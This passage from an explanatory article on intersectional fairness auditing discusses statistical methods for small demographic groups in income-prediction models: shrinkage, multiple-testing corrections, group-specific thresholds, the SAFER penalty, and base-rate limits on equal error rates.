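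Some small groups had gaps above the tolerance that the statistical test could not distinguish from chance, while some large groups had clearly real gaps within the tolerance. No single cutoff for Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted gap could reproduce the test's decisions either.

The 1,097 violations come to about 55 per split, out of at most 89 groups. A perfect model would also have many such violations, because they are gaps in selection rates and some groups have few high earners. Few people under 18, for example, earn more than $50,000. The count alone therefore doesn't show that the model is very unfair. The intervals for equal opportunity gaps were wider because they use only the high earners.

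### Borrowing information from other groups

If 15 people are too few, a researcher can use data on similar people. Foulds measured how quickly groups in UCI Adult shrink as the data are divided by more attributes. Dividing the records by sex leaves at least 9,216 people in each group. Dividing them by nationality as well (US or other) leaves 963 in the smallest group, and adding race leaves 5, even after merging the two smallest race categories.

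Foulds compares several Bayesian models for estimating the rates of such groups, including a hierarchical logistic regression. For group g, with its attributes coded as a_g, the model is

log(r_g / (1 − r_g)) ~ Normal(c + β·a_g, σ²).

The term c + β·a_g is the prediction for a group if the effects of race, sex and nationality simply add up. The spread σ, which is estimated from the data, measures how far groups typically depart from that prediction. The estimated rate for a group with thousands of records stays close to its measured rate, while the estimate for a group of five moves most of the way towards the prediction.

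One experiment estimated how often a classifier predicted a high income in each UCI Adult group, and scored the estimates on new people. The score is the average log-probability of the actual predictions, so values closer to zero are better:

| Method | All available records | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | −0.359 | −0.396 |
| Measured rate with smoothing | −0.358 | −0.366 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | −0.350 | −0.352 |
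| Hierarchical logistic regression | −0.353 | −0.353 |

Logistic regression with a tenth of the records did better than the measured rates with all of them. But most of the improvement in the small sample came from smoothing alone, which suggests that the main problem was extreme rates in tiny groups. Logistic regression did less well on COMPAS, where it was worse than the measured rates at estimating actual reoffending from a tenth of the data (−0.681 compared with −0.674 to −0.675). COMPAS had only eight groups after merging, so there was less to gain from borrowing information across groups, and a wrong assumption about the groups could do more harm.

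These scores measure how well a method predicts individual outcomes. Herlihy and colleagues tested more directly whether the estimated rates were close to the true ones. Their structured regression chooses coefficients θ that minimise

Σ (measured rate − predicted rate)² / σ_g² + λ × Σ|θ_j|,

where the first sum runs over groups and σ_g² is the squared standard error of a group's measured rate. Dividing by σ_g² gives imprecise rates less influence. The second sum is a penalty that removes effects for which the data provide little support. With λ = 0, the regression reproduces the measured rates, and with a very large λ it gives every group the same rate. Herlihy and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the regression on part of the data and checking it on the rest.

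For the diabetes patients, the regression had an indicator for each of the 32 combinations of race, age and sex, ten more for the separate attributes, and seven other variables such as the number of earlier hospital visits. The researchers drew 20 samples of 5,000 from 73,988 hospital admissions, which they treated as the whole population, so they knew the true rates. The gains in accuracy mentioned earlier held on average across six measures and were largest for groups of 25 or fewer.

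The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a 20% reduction is like having 23 people instead of 15. Borrowing information therefore improves the estimate for a small group much more than it narrows the interval. Two older and simpler shrinkage methods were about as accurate, so a researcher can get most of the benefit without the full regression.

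The method can remove a real disparity. In model A, the women's rate is 12 points below the men's among both White and Black people. If we assume the same difference among Native Americans and fit it to their 40 high earners, the estimate is 57% for the men and 45% for the women. The women's measured rate was 40%, and the earlier pooling example, which moved it towards the average of all groups, gave 51%. The estimate therefore depends considerably on which groups we assume are similar.

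If the model has a problem that affects only Native American women, assuming that the effects of race and sex add up means treating part of that problem as noise. Finding such problems is a main reason for crossing race with sex. Both methods allow a group to depart from the pattern, but only if it has enough data, and 15 people are often too few. In the speech recognition data, structured regression moved the estimates for the two most extreme groups, Black men and White women, towards the average.

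### Testing many groups at once

Suppose a model treats all 18 race-sex groups equally and an auditor tests each one at the 5% level. On average, 0.9 groups will show a false violation, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 60%. Comparing every pair of groups would take 153 tests and produce nearly eight false violations on average.

Sutariya and Petersen advise against testing every pair of groups, because correcting for so many tests can hide real differences. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. Native American women and White men were chosen that way, because they had the lowest and highest rates. Six groups form 15 pairs, and the result remains significant if we multiply its p-value by 15. It would not remain significant if the same two groups had been the extremes among 18 groups, which form 153 pairs.

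Their toolbox instead compares each group with people who differ from it on every attribute. For Native American women, these are White and Black men, whose rate is 79%. The gap is 39 points, compared with 34 when the comparison group is everyone else. This method needs only one test per group, but it leaves out Native American men and all other women.

Two common methods correct for the number of tests. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which the toolbox uses, limits the chance of even one false violation. For m tests, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported violations that are false. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and reports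 the groups with the k smallest p-values.

The choice can decide the result for a small group. Suppose the six groups in model A were part of an audit of 18, the other 12 showed no disparity, and the p-values stayed the same:

| Group | Rank | p-value | Holm–Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 4 | 0.0028 | 0.0033 | 0.0111 |
| Native American women | 5 | 0.0046 | 0.0036 | 0.0139 |

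Both methods report a disparity for Black men, but only Benjamini–Hochberg reports one for Native American women. Benjamini–Hochberg is the better choice for a first screening, when someone will examine the reported groups more closely. Holm–Bonferroni makes more sense if falsely reporting even one disparity would have serious consequences.

Auditors often use a single test for whether any disparity exists, which doesn't identify the groups affected. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), Cherian and Candès develop methods with statistical guarantees for two more specific tasks. "Flagging" identifies groups that suffer a harmful disparity, and "certification" identifies groups for which the model performs adequately, though a group can be neither flagged nor certified.

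Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, also limit the expected share of false flags. Their method can test whether a disparity exceeds a chosen tolerance instead of whether it is exactly zero, so trivial gaps in very large groups don't count as violations. The guarantee is asymptotic (it holds as the sample grows), so it is least dependable for the smallest groups.

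Corrections are more complicated when groups overlap. An audit that tests women, Black women and Black women over 65 includes the last group in all three tests. Himmelreich and colleagues leave this problem in their own tests to future work. Groups formed only by crossing race with sex don't share members, although their comparison groups do.

### The significant excess score

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* counts only the part of a group's gap between zero and the nearer end of its confidence interval, and calls this part the "significant excess". The intervals come from the size-adaptive procedure of Ferrara and colleagues. The paper also bases a training penalty on the same idea.

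In model A, the excess is about 15 points for Black women, 12 for White men, 9 for Native American women, 7 for White women, 3 for Black men and zero for Native American men. Native American women have the largest measured gap, but Black women have the largest gap that the data can confirm. The overall score is the average of the six excesses, 7.7 points.

The same paper reports an audit of UCI Adult, using a neural network trained on a tenth of the records and tested on the rest. The researchers formed groups from race, sex, four age bands and US or foreign origin, using each attribute alone and in every combination. Over ten random splits, an average of about 221 groups had a defined equal opportunity gap, and about 61 of these gaps remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The number of significant gaps varied between splits by about 9 either way.

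With a false discovery rate of 5%, we would expect about three of the 61 significant gaps to be false. Because the groups overlap, one problem can also produce several gaps. If the model does badly for women, the same gap can appear for White women, US-born White women, and US-born White women aged 25 to 45. The other 160 groups may also have real gaps that did not reach statistical significance. In German credit data, the average was 0.3 significant gaps among 31 groups, but this is weak evidence that the model was fair because there were only 500 test records.

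The correction applies to the count of significant gaps but not to the score, which uses ordinary 95% intervals. About one in twenty groups with no true gap will still have an interval that excludes zero, so some noise remains in the score.

The score also depends on how the groups are defined. Splitting groups can never reduce the maximum gap, but it can make this score look much better. For example, adding 12 tiny groups with no confirmed disparity to model A's six would lower the average from 7.7 to 2.6 points, even though the model would treat the original six the same way. Readers therefore need to know how many groups contributed zero.

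### Who carries the burden of proof

In all the tests for a violation, the model counts as fair until the data prove otherwise. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimist, who likewise assumes that every group meets a minimum standard until the data prove otherwise, and a pessimist, who assumes that some group falls short until the data clearly show that none does.

Suppose the standard is a true positive rate of 50%. By earlier estimates, the eight smallest race and sex groups in California average about 14 high earners each. For a group with 14 high earners, the optimist rejects the model if it identifies four or fewer of them, and the pessimist accepts it only if it identifies at least ten. If the true rate were 30%, the optimist would still accept the model 42% of the time. If it were 60%, the pessimist would not accept the model 72% of the time.

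Small groups therefore tend to pass under the first presumption and fail under the second, regardless of how the model treats them. If the measured rate is 60%, the pessimist needs data on about 65 high earners to confirm that the true rate is above 50%. In a state such as Utah, where the smallest groups have about two high earners each, the pessimist could almost never approve a model if results for those groups were reported separately.

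Himmelreich and colleagues compare the optimist's rule to the legal principle that people are innocent until proven guilty. The analogy favours a developer accused of discrimination, but it is less convincing for the people affected, who can lack protection simply because the data include few members of their group.

Testing more groups also raises the optimist's chance of a false alarm, because the optimist rejects the model if any group fails. The test therefore needs a correction. The pessimist accepts the model only if every group passes, so a wrong acceptance requires a group that is truly below the standard to pass by luck. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many groups there are.

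Their formula is unreliable for tiny groups because it uses the usual standard error, which is zero when the observed rate is 100%. If a group has one high earner and the model identifies that person, the lower limit on the group's true positive rate is 100%, and the pessimist would accept the group based on one prediction. A Wilson interval at the same confidence level gives a lower limit of 27%.

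Cherian and Candès distinguish between flagging and certifying, which makes it possible to report results without first choosing a presumption. With a tolerance of 10 points below everyone else and the table's intervals for model A, Black women are clearly beyond the tolerance and White men are clearly within it. The other four groups are undecided, so the optimist would pass them and the pessimist would not. They include Native American women, whose interval runs from 54 to 9 points below everyone else.

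It also matters why a group's result is undecided. White women and Black men have measured gaps close to the 10-point tolerance, so it makes little practical difference which side they are on. For Native American women, the true gap could be anywhere from just inside the tolerance to more than 50 points, and for Native American men it could be anywhere from zero to about 33 points. Only more data can narrow these ranges.

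## Choosing groups when adjusting a model for fairness

A researcher who adjusts a model to reduce a gap chooses groups twice. The fairness method uses the training groups to change the model, and the researcher then measures the gap between the evaluation groups. Most studies use the same groups for both, which makes it easy to overlook that the choices are separate. For example, a researcher could train with three race groups and report results for six groups defined by race and sex.

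Suppose a method gives more weight to the high earners in any group whose true positive rate is below the overall rate, and less weight to those in any group above it. Suppose also that the training data have the same rates as model A in the six-group example, where the overall rate is 74%. If the training groups are the three races, the method reduces the weight of every White high earner because the rate for White people is 75.4%. This includes White women, whose own rate is only 68%. If the training groups are race crossed with sex, the method instead increases the weight of high-earning White women, but the weight for Native American women then depends on 15 people.

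### How fairness methods use group labels

Reweighting changes how much each training record counts. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, every group has its own weights for high earners and low earners. The algorithm calculates each group's true positive rate. If that rate is above the overall rate, the algorithm lowers the weight of the group's high earners; otherwise, it raises the weight. Training then continues with the new weights.

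Constrained training limits or penalizes gaps between the training groups. A common version, exponentiated gradient, trains a model, checks which groups exceed the limit, gives more weight to the errors that cause those gaps, and trains again. The final prediction comes from a mixture of these models.

Group-specific thresholds leave the trained model unchanged. The researcher uses the model's scores on held-out records to choose a cutoff for each group, so that the groups' error rates are close together. Anyone who uses the model then has to know each new person's group.

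The first two approaches can change the whole model in response to a group's records, while the third fits only one or two numbers per group. This difference matters most for small groups.

### One, two or more than ten Asian and Pacific Islander groups

Wang and colleagues tested whether training with finer groups reduces the gaps between fine evaluation groups. They used California's 2018 records for ACSIncome and for ACSTravelTime, which predicts whether a commute takes more than 20 minutes. The data included White people, Black people and the detailed Asian and Pacific Islander groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian people. Each detailed group had to have at least 300 people, including at least 30 with each outcome.

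They trained an ordinary neural network and five fairness methods on the same people with three sets of labels:

- one group for all Asian people and Pacific Islanders
- two groups, Asian people and Pacific Islanders
- more than ten detailed groups

Each evaluation used the largest difference in true positive rates among the detailed groups, leaving out White and Black people. The true positive rates were again average probabilities.

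Training with the detailed labels gave the smallest gap for some combinations of method and task, but coarser labels did better for others, even though the evaluation used the detailed groups. On the commuting task, the method of Kearns and colleagues, trained with two groups, had the smallest gap of any method, at 3 ± 1 points.

Noise could explain some of these reversals. The researchers used 49% of the records for training, 21% for choosing settings and 30% for testing. A group that only just qualified, with 30 positive outcomes, would have about 15 of them in the training data, 6 in the validation data and 9 in the test data. The maximum gap across more than ten groups, some this small, is therefore partly due to chance. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that the finest labels are always best for training, but weaker evidence that any particular coarser grouping is better.

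### People coded as Some Other Race

In the second case study, Wang and colleagues tried three approaches from the social sciences for handling people whose race code is Some Other Race. They kept these people as a separate group, reassigned each of them to the race group of the person in the data with the closest features, or left them out of training. They then tested the model's accuracy for these people under each approach.

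There was reason to expect separate treatment to work best, because 97% of the people who chose this category in the 2000 census also said they were Hispanic, which makes it more coherent than its name suggests. Keeping the group separate was often the best option on ACSEmployment, the task of predicting who has a job, but on ACSIncome no option was best for every method. With reweighting and with a constrained method similar to exponentiated gradient, reassigning people gave higher accuracy on ACSIncome than keeping them as a separate group. Two of the six methods could not make predictions for a group that was missing from the training data, so they have no result for leaving people out.

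Accuracy is an awkward measure here because it can be high even when the true positive rate is low. In the California sample of Pfohl and colleagues, a model that predicted a low income for every Hispanic person would be right 80% of the time but miss every high earner. We therefore can't tell from the case study which approach would give the smallest equal opportunity gap. Distance in the features is also only one possible rule for reassigning people, and the researchers warn that another might give different results.

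They also object to reassignment because moving people into a category they did not choose can be harmful in itself. In their example, an algorithm places a non-binary person in a gender group to which the person does not belong. They consider reassignment more acceptable when someone who knows about the groups supervises it. A researcher who reassigns people for training can still keep the original codes for evaluation.

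### Why coarser training groups can work better

Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the results on Asian and Pacific Islander groups. A model may overfit when groups are small, learning the peculiarities of a few training records. Some groups may also be similar enough that the model does better by treating them as one.

A separate experiment tested how similar Black women, Black men, White women and White men are to one another. Each model was trained on only one group, with the same number of records for every group, and tested on Black women. The table gives the AUC in percent, which measures how well each model ranks people. The margins of error are 1 or 2 points.

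| Task | Trained on Black women | Trained on White women | Trained on Black men | Trained on White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health insurance | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Long commutes | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

For income, the choice of training group made almost no difference. For commuting, a model trained on White men ranked Black women much less accurately than one trained on Black women. The researchers then searched for the mix of Black men and White women that worked best for Black women. Adding Black women to this mix barely improved the AUC for health insurance but did improve it for commuting, though the commuting results were noisy.

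This suggests that training on ACSIncome can use data from larger groups to make predictions for smaller ones without much loss, at least for these four groups. But the AUC only measures how well the scores rank people. A model could rank Black women correctly by income and still give nearly all of them a score below 50%, and so miss most of the high earners among them. Using a separate threshold for each group could correct that without training separate models.

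When choosing groups for training, the researchers recommend using both knowledge of the groups and experiments, because the best labels differed between methods even on the same task. They expect finer labels to be safer for setting thresholds, which involves fitting very few numbers per group. For evaluation, they recommend using the finest groups available, with error bars for the small groups, and also reporting results for the larger groups. If the data lack a distinction that experts consider important, the researchers suggest collecting it, with attention to privacy.

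The advice on evaluation seems right, because a researcher can merge the results later. The advice on training needs some care, because trying several sets of labels and keeping the one with the smallest maximum gap favors sets that did well by chance in the smallest groups. A researcher who does this needs a final test set that wasn't used to choose the labels.

### Comparing 11,000 models

The largest comparison of fairness methods on census data favours the simplest of them. Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of the five Folktables tasks, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations. The combinations paired four standard types of model with five fairness methods or with none. Further experiments on two race groups and on medical survey data brought the total to 11,000 models.

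They argue that two mistakes distorted earlier comparisons. One is comparing a method that removes the gap completely with one that only reduces it, since removing the last few points usually lowers accuracy the most. The other is comparing methods built on different models, since the method that performs best may have started with more accurate scores.

Their solution to the second problem is "unprocessing", which means taking any model, including one trained for fairness, and choosing the group thresholds that maximise accuracy with no fairness limit. The resulting accuracy shows how good the underlying scores are. They then pick the model with the highest accuracy after this step and adjust its thresholds to meet a series of limits on the gap, from zero upwards.

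On every task, this one model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all 1,000 trained models at every level of the gap, within the margins of error. Exponentiated gradient and a fairness-constrained version of boosted trees were the best of the other methods, though exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. Methods that altered the data before training did poorly.

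Ordinary boosted trees produced the most accurate scores on ACSIncome, but on three of the other tasks the most accurate scores came from boosted trees combined with a fairness method, apparently because the method helped the model to generalise.

The gap depended heavily on which groups were included. With four groups (White, Black, Asian and Some Other Race), the most accurate ACSIncome model had a gap of 38 points in either true or false positive rates. With only White and Black people in the data, the gap was 16 points. In this comparison, threshold adjustment was the best method with either set of groups.

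In the ranking experiments of Wang and colleagues, however, the method with the smallest gap changed with the choice of groups. Those experiments did not include the threshold method, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

### Thresholds for sparse groups

Cruz and Hardt's main experiment used four large race groups and did not cross race with sex, so there is reason to doubt that the result holds for intersectional groups with few people.

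First, a threshold fitted on few people is imprecise. Earlier estimates for California gave the eight smallest race and sex groups an average of about 14 high earners in a fifth of the one-year file, the same share of the data that Cruz and Hardt used to choose thresholds. If a researcher picks the threshold at which the model identifies 10 of the 14, or 71%, the true positive rate among new people from the same group could plausibly be anywhere between 42% and 87%. With 1,000 high earners, it would be within about 3 points of the target.

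Requiring exactly equal true and false positive rates across groups can also reduce accuracy, because the researcher can only use combinations of the two rates that the model can achieve for every group. As Cruz and Hardt explain, all groups but one may then get less accurate predictions than the model could provide, with some predictions chosen at random. If the group that sets the limit has only 14 high earners and the model happens to rank them badly, that chance result lowers accuracy for everyone else. Allowing the rates to differ by a few percentage points reduces this loss.

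The theoretical support is also weaker for small groups. Cruz and Hardt cite a theorem that adjusted thresholds are close to optimal if the model's scores are close to the best possible scores, where closeness is the squared error averaged over everyone. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of the data and its average squared error is 0.1, which is very large. The group adds only 0.0001 to the overall average, so the scores can be very close to the best possible overall and still be poor for that group.

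More complicated methods do not necessarily do better, because they have to learn from the same few people and have more ways to overfit. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* objects that thresholds become impractical when attributes produce a huge number of groups, but race and sex produce at most 18. A reasonable compromise is to let several small groups, such as American Indian, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander women, share a threshold, and to report their results separately where each group is large enough.

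### Improving the worst group

Some recent methods do use intersectional groups in training. Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025), in *M2FGB*, adapted boosted trees to improve results for the worst-off group instead of shrinking the gap. Their model minimises

(1 − λ) × average loss + λ × loss of the worst group,

where the loss measures how far the predictions are from the truth and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the worst group. Before adding each new tree, the algorithm shifts weight towards the groups with the highest losses. When the aim is a high true positive rate, the group's loss covers only its high earners.

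For ACSIncome, Pereira and colleagues crossed sex with four race groups (White, African-American, Asian and everyone else). The smallest of the eight resulting groups, Asian women, had 28,599 training records, or 3% of the total, so none of the groups is sparse. Native American women are grouped with women of several other races under "everyone else", and the algorithm uses only that group's average loss.

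The method achieved a better worst-group true positive rate than ordinary boosted trees, which did badly on this measure at every setting. It took 2.3 times as long to train, while an earlier method with the same aim took 24 times as long. But when the researchers used accuracy as the measure for each group, the new method did only about as well as ordinary boosted trees on ACSIncome, because reducing the overall error had already helped the worst group as much as the special training did.

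They also report that the search for the best settings overfitted the validation records of the worst-performing group, usually the smallest, because worst-group accuracy is calculated from that group alone. Values of λ close to 1 could also harm training, most clearly on their two smaller datasets, where the smallest groups had 78 and 256 training records. If this happens with 256 records, it is likely to happen with the smallest census groups in a single state.

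### Adding groups only when the model fails them

Němeček and colleagues avoid choosing a short list of training groups in advance. They use mixed-integer optimisation, a technique for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as yes-or-no predictions. Writing a constraint for each of the 1,229 possible groups in their California income data would slow the training down, so the solver adds constraints one at a time:

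1. Find a model that satisfies the constraints so far.
2. Search all the groups for one whose size-weighted gap in false positive rates is above the limit of 0.01.
3. If there is one, add a constraint for it and return to the first step. If not, keep the model.

On average, about four constraints were enough to bring all 1,229 groups within the limit on the training data, and the models lost only a little accuracy. On new data, the largest violation was slightly above the limit, but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit. With a broader definition of a group, the solver added about 11 constraints, and the models usually met the limit on new data too.

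The number of constraints is low partly because the smallest groups never trigger one. With size weighting, these groups stay within a limit of 0.01 however the model treats them, so the method never adjusts the model for them.

### Foundation models and single attributes

In the fairness-trained tabular foundation model of Kenfack and colleagues, the user marks one column of the labelled examples as sensitive. During training, a second part of the network is trained to predict this column from the network's internal representation of each person, while the rest of the network is trained to make that prediction fail. This leaves the model with less information about the sensitive attribute, including information from proxies. The model does not need new people's values for that attribute.

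Averaged over the 120 census tasks, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 (standard foundation model) | 77.0% | 12.1 points | 9.8 points |
| Boosted trees | 74.4% | 11.6 points | 9.7 points |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 points | 9.4 points |
| Fair foundation model, low fairness weight | 72.9% | 7.7 points | 6.5 points |
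| Fair foundation model, high fairness weight | 68.8% | 5.9 points | 2.5 points |

With the low weight, the model was about as accurate as logistic regression and had clearly smaller gaps. The high weight reduced the equal opportunity gap by three quarters compared with the standard foundation model, but lowered accuracy by 8 points.

The researchers measured these gaps between men and women, people on either side of age 25, and White and Black people, but never between groups defined by more than one attribute. A model that hides sex and race separately could still treat Black women differently from both Black men and White women. A user could presumably mark a combined race and sex column, but the study provides no evidence of how well that would work.

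Even when groups are defined by a single attribute, some of the measured gaps may be noise. The tasks had between about 3,500 and 12,000 records, with a fifth used for testing, and the eight states included Maine, where few people are Black. The average absolute gap includes chance differences in such small groups, for both the standard models and the fair one.

The ranking of methods also changed with the attribute. On Alabama's ACSIncome data, Kenfack and colleagues compared their model with standard methods trained by exponentiated gradient. For sex, their model matched or improved on the best combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity gap. For age, exponentiated gradient did better. Neither result shows which approach would do better by race and sex, so anyone choosing between them for that purpose would need to test both.

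### Penalising only the part of a gap that exceeds noise

Most of these methods treat a 14-point gap in a group of 25 the same as a 14-point gap in a group of 4,000. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls such methods "certainty-blind" and argues that they cause fairness overfitting. To close a gap that arose by chance, the model has to learn whatever distinguishes a few training records. The gap disappears in the training data, but new members of the group do not benefit and the predictions become less accurate.

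The paper's alternative is a training penalty named SAFER, which applies the idea of the significant-excess score during training, so only the part of a gap beyond an allowance for noise counts. For the equal opportunity gap, the evidence for a difference is

Λ = 2 × Σ O × ln(O / E).

The sum has four terms: the high earners the model identifies and those it misses, in the group and outside it. O is the actual count and E is the count we would expect if the group and everyone else had the same true positive rate. Leaving aside some smoothing, the penalty for a group is

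max(0, |gap| − 1.96 × |gap| / √Λ),

and the total is the average over all groups. The penalty is zero unless √Λ is above 1.96, the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

If model A's counts came from training data, four of its groups would have these penalties:

| Group | High earners | Gap from everyone else | Allowance for noise | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 4,000 | 14 points | 2 points | 12 points |
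| Black men | 300 | 8 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Native American men | 25 | 14 points | 18 points | 0 |
| Native American women | 15 | 34 points | 24 points | 10 points |

A penalty on the raw gap would put more pressure on the model to change its predictions for Native American men than for Black men. SAFER does the opposite, because only the gap for Black men is clearly larger than chance alone would explain.

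The training procedure treats the allowance as fixed at each step so that the model can't reduce the penalty by making a group's rate look more uncertain instead of closing the gap. The penalty also uses a smoothed count of predictions on each side of the cutoff, because similar average probabilities can hide a large gap in predictions. If everyone in one group has a score of 49% and everyone in another has 51%, the averages differ by only 2 points, but with a 50% cutoff the model predicts a high income for nobody in the first group and everybody in the second.

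If every gap is well below its allowance, SAFER's penalty barely changes the trained model. If every gap is well above it, SAFER works much like an ordinary penalty. The benefit comes when some gaps are statistically clear and others are not. In experiments with sparse intersectional groups, SAFER gave better combinations of fairness and accuracy than the comparison methods, and it kept the original accuracy when no disparity was statistically clear. Removing any part of the method caused the predicted failure in at least one of several datasets, some of which were designed to provoke it.

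A drawback of SAFER is that it does not correct real disparities in small groups. If the model truly identifies 60% of high-earning Native American men and 74% of other high earners, the penalty stays at zero until the training data include about 40 of these men. Until then, the model is almost the same for them as one trained without considering fairness towards them. A five-year file would include about 125 of these men instead of 25, and the same 14-point gap would then carry a penalty of about 6 points.

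## Interpreting a gap between intersectional groups

In the six-group example, model A's true positive rate is 26 points lower for Black women than for White men. With 300 high earners among the Black women and 4,000 among the White men, a gap that large is not due to chance, but a significance test can't distinguish between its possible causes. The model may have learned too little about Black women, they may have different jobs and qualifications from White men, or employers may pay them less for the same work.

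### How different base rates lead to different errors

Suppose a model predicts income from education alone, and that in each of two groups, 70% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates have a high income. The model gives every graduate a 70% chance of a high income and everyone else a 20% chance, so it is calibrated for both groups. With a cutoff of 50%, it predicts a high income only for graduates.

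| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 500 | 200 |
| Other people | 500 | 800 |
| High earners | 450 | 300 |
| High earners the model identifies | 350 | 140 |
| True positive rate | 77.8% | 46.7% |
| Low earners | 550 | 700 |
| Low earners predicted to be high earners | 150 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 27.3% | 8.6% |

The equal opportunity gap is 31 percentage points, even though the model estimates each person's chance of being a high earner as accurately as their education allows. The gap arises because the model misses high earners without a degree, who make up 53% of high earners in group B but only 22% in group A.

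This is a case of the general limit mentioned earlier: when base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot be calibrated for every group and also have equal error rates. The proof is short if we measure errors by average scores. Let p be a group's base rate, a the average score of its high earners and b the average score of its low earners. In a calibrated model, the average score of the whole group equals p, so

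p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, which gives p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − a).

Two groups with the same a and the same b would therefore have the same base rate, unless the model is perfect, in which case a is 1, b is 0 and the right-hand side is undefined. Wang and colleagues use averages like a as their true positive rates, so the limit applies directly to the kind of rate they report.

Despite this limit, a researcher can equalise the true positive rates by using a separate cutoff for each group. In the example, this would require the model to also select about 467 of group B's 800 non-graduates at random. Group B's true positive rate would rise to 77.8%, but four in five of the extra people selected would be low earners. Its false positive rate would rise to 62%, compared with 27% in group A.

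Crossing race with sex usually worsens this conflict, because the largest difference in base rates between groups can grow but not shrink. In UCI Adult, 30% of White men and 6% of Black women have a high income. For a calibrated model, the ratio b / (1 − a) must then be nearly seven times as large for White men as for Black women.

### More data and a later year

A common response to unequal error rates is to collect more data. Ding and colleagues compared boosted trees on their reconstruction of the 1994 data with boosted trees on ACSIncome:

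| | 1994 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, White people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

Ding and colleagues contrast the gap in income prediction with the one in face recognition. After researchers found that commercial systems did badly on women with darker skin, IBM retrained its system on more diverse images and reported a tenfold drop in error for this group. A photograph usually contains enough information to recognise the face, so with enough data the error can approach zero for everyone. A census record doesn't contain enough information to determine a person's income, and Ding and colleagues attribute the lasting gap to social inequality reflected in the data.

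The explanation is plausible, but the table is weak evidence that the gap grew. If the 1994 test set was the same size as in the income-threshold experiment, it included only about 165 high-earning Black people. The margin of error for this group's true positive rate would be about 8 points, so the 3.3-point increase could easily be noise, even ignoring the change in what $50,000 was worth. The 2018 result alone is more informative because it shows that a clear gap can remain with 1.6 million records.

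Sample size can still matter for a small group. The White–Black comparison involves two large groups, and a model may have learned all it can about them but still have too few records of Alaska Native women to learn from.

### When the best possible model has a gap

Pfohl and colleagues generalise the point about education. They examine how the best possible model would perform under different assumptions about how the data arose, and represent each assumption as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The features cause the outcome in some graphs, as when education and occupation affect income, while the outcome causes the features in others, as when a disease causes symptoms.

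| Situation | Example | Is the best model calibrated for every group? | Does it have equal true and false positive rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One group has fewer graduates, but people with the same features have the same chance of a high income | Yes | Not in general |
| Outcome shift | Employers pay one group less for the same work | Only guaranteed if it receives group membership | Not in general |
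| Label shift | A disease is more common in one group but has the same symptoms in both | Only guaranteed if it receives group membership | Only guaranteed if it does not receive group membership |
| Presentation shift | A disease is equally common but has different symptoms in each group | Only guaranteed if it receives group membership | Not in general |

In all of these situations, even the best model may perform better for some groups than for others on some measures. Equal performance is therefore the wrong expectation when the data represent the population accurately, the groups differ in their features or outcomes, and the goal is to predict as well as possible for each group. Label shift is a partial exception, because even a poor model should then have equal true and false positive rates across groups if it doesn't receive group membership. Income prediction is mostly closer to the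 first two situations.

Pfohl and colleagues reweight the test data to find out how much of a difference in performance comes from the features. For group B, they weight each person in proportion to the chance that someone with the same features belongs to group B. They then compare group B's performance with the weighted performance of the whole population. In the education example, the weighted population matches group B in both its share of graduates (20%) and its true positive rate (46.7%), so education accounts for the whole gap.

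They applied this to the California records from the five-year file ending in 2018, using the six combined race and ethnicity groups described earlier. They trained boosted trees in three ways: without race and ethnicity, with the combined variable as a feature, and separately for each group. For comparison, they did the same for predicting who has public health insurance.

Adding race and ethnicity improved the income predictions only slightly, but it improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group. The features also explained more of the differences in performance on ACSIncome than on the insurance task. This suggests that the education example fits the racial gaps on ACSIncome in California better than it fits the gaps on the insurance task.

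The exception was the merged "Other" group, whose scores were inaccurate. Adding the combined variable did not correct them, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group badly because the group had so few records.

The word "explained" calls for care because discrimination can affect occupation and working hours, which are both among the features. If employers keep Black women out of well-paid occupations, the reweighting attributes the resulting gap to occupation, but this doesn't show that the gap is harmless.

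A poor model can also pass the check. Suppose a model isn't given group membership, ignores education, and predicts a low income for all nurses, most of whom are women. Its errors would be the same for men and women with identical features, so the features would appear to explain the gap even though a better model could reduce it. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish errors due to poor fit from errors that even the best model would make.

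Features that nearly reveal group membership cause another problem. If almost everyone with a given set of features belongs to one group, the weighted population consists mostly of that group, and the two figures will agree whatever the cause of the gap. Place of birth identifies many Hispanic and Asian people in California, and it is a feature of ACSIncome but not of the insurance task. This may be part of the reason the features explained more on ACSIncome.

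The groups in this analysis combine race with ethnicity but not with sex, so the results don't show whether the features would explain a gap between, say, Hispanic women and White men equally well.

### Whether a gap is specific to the intersection

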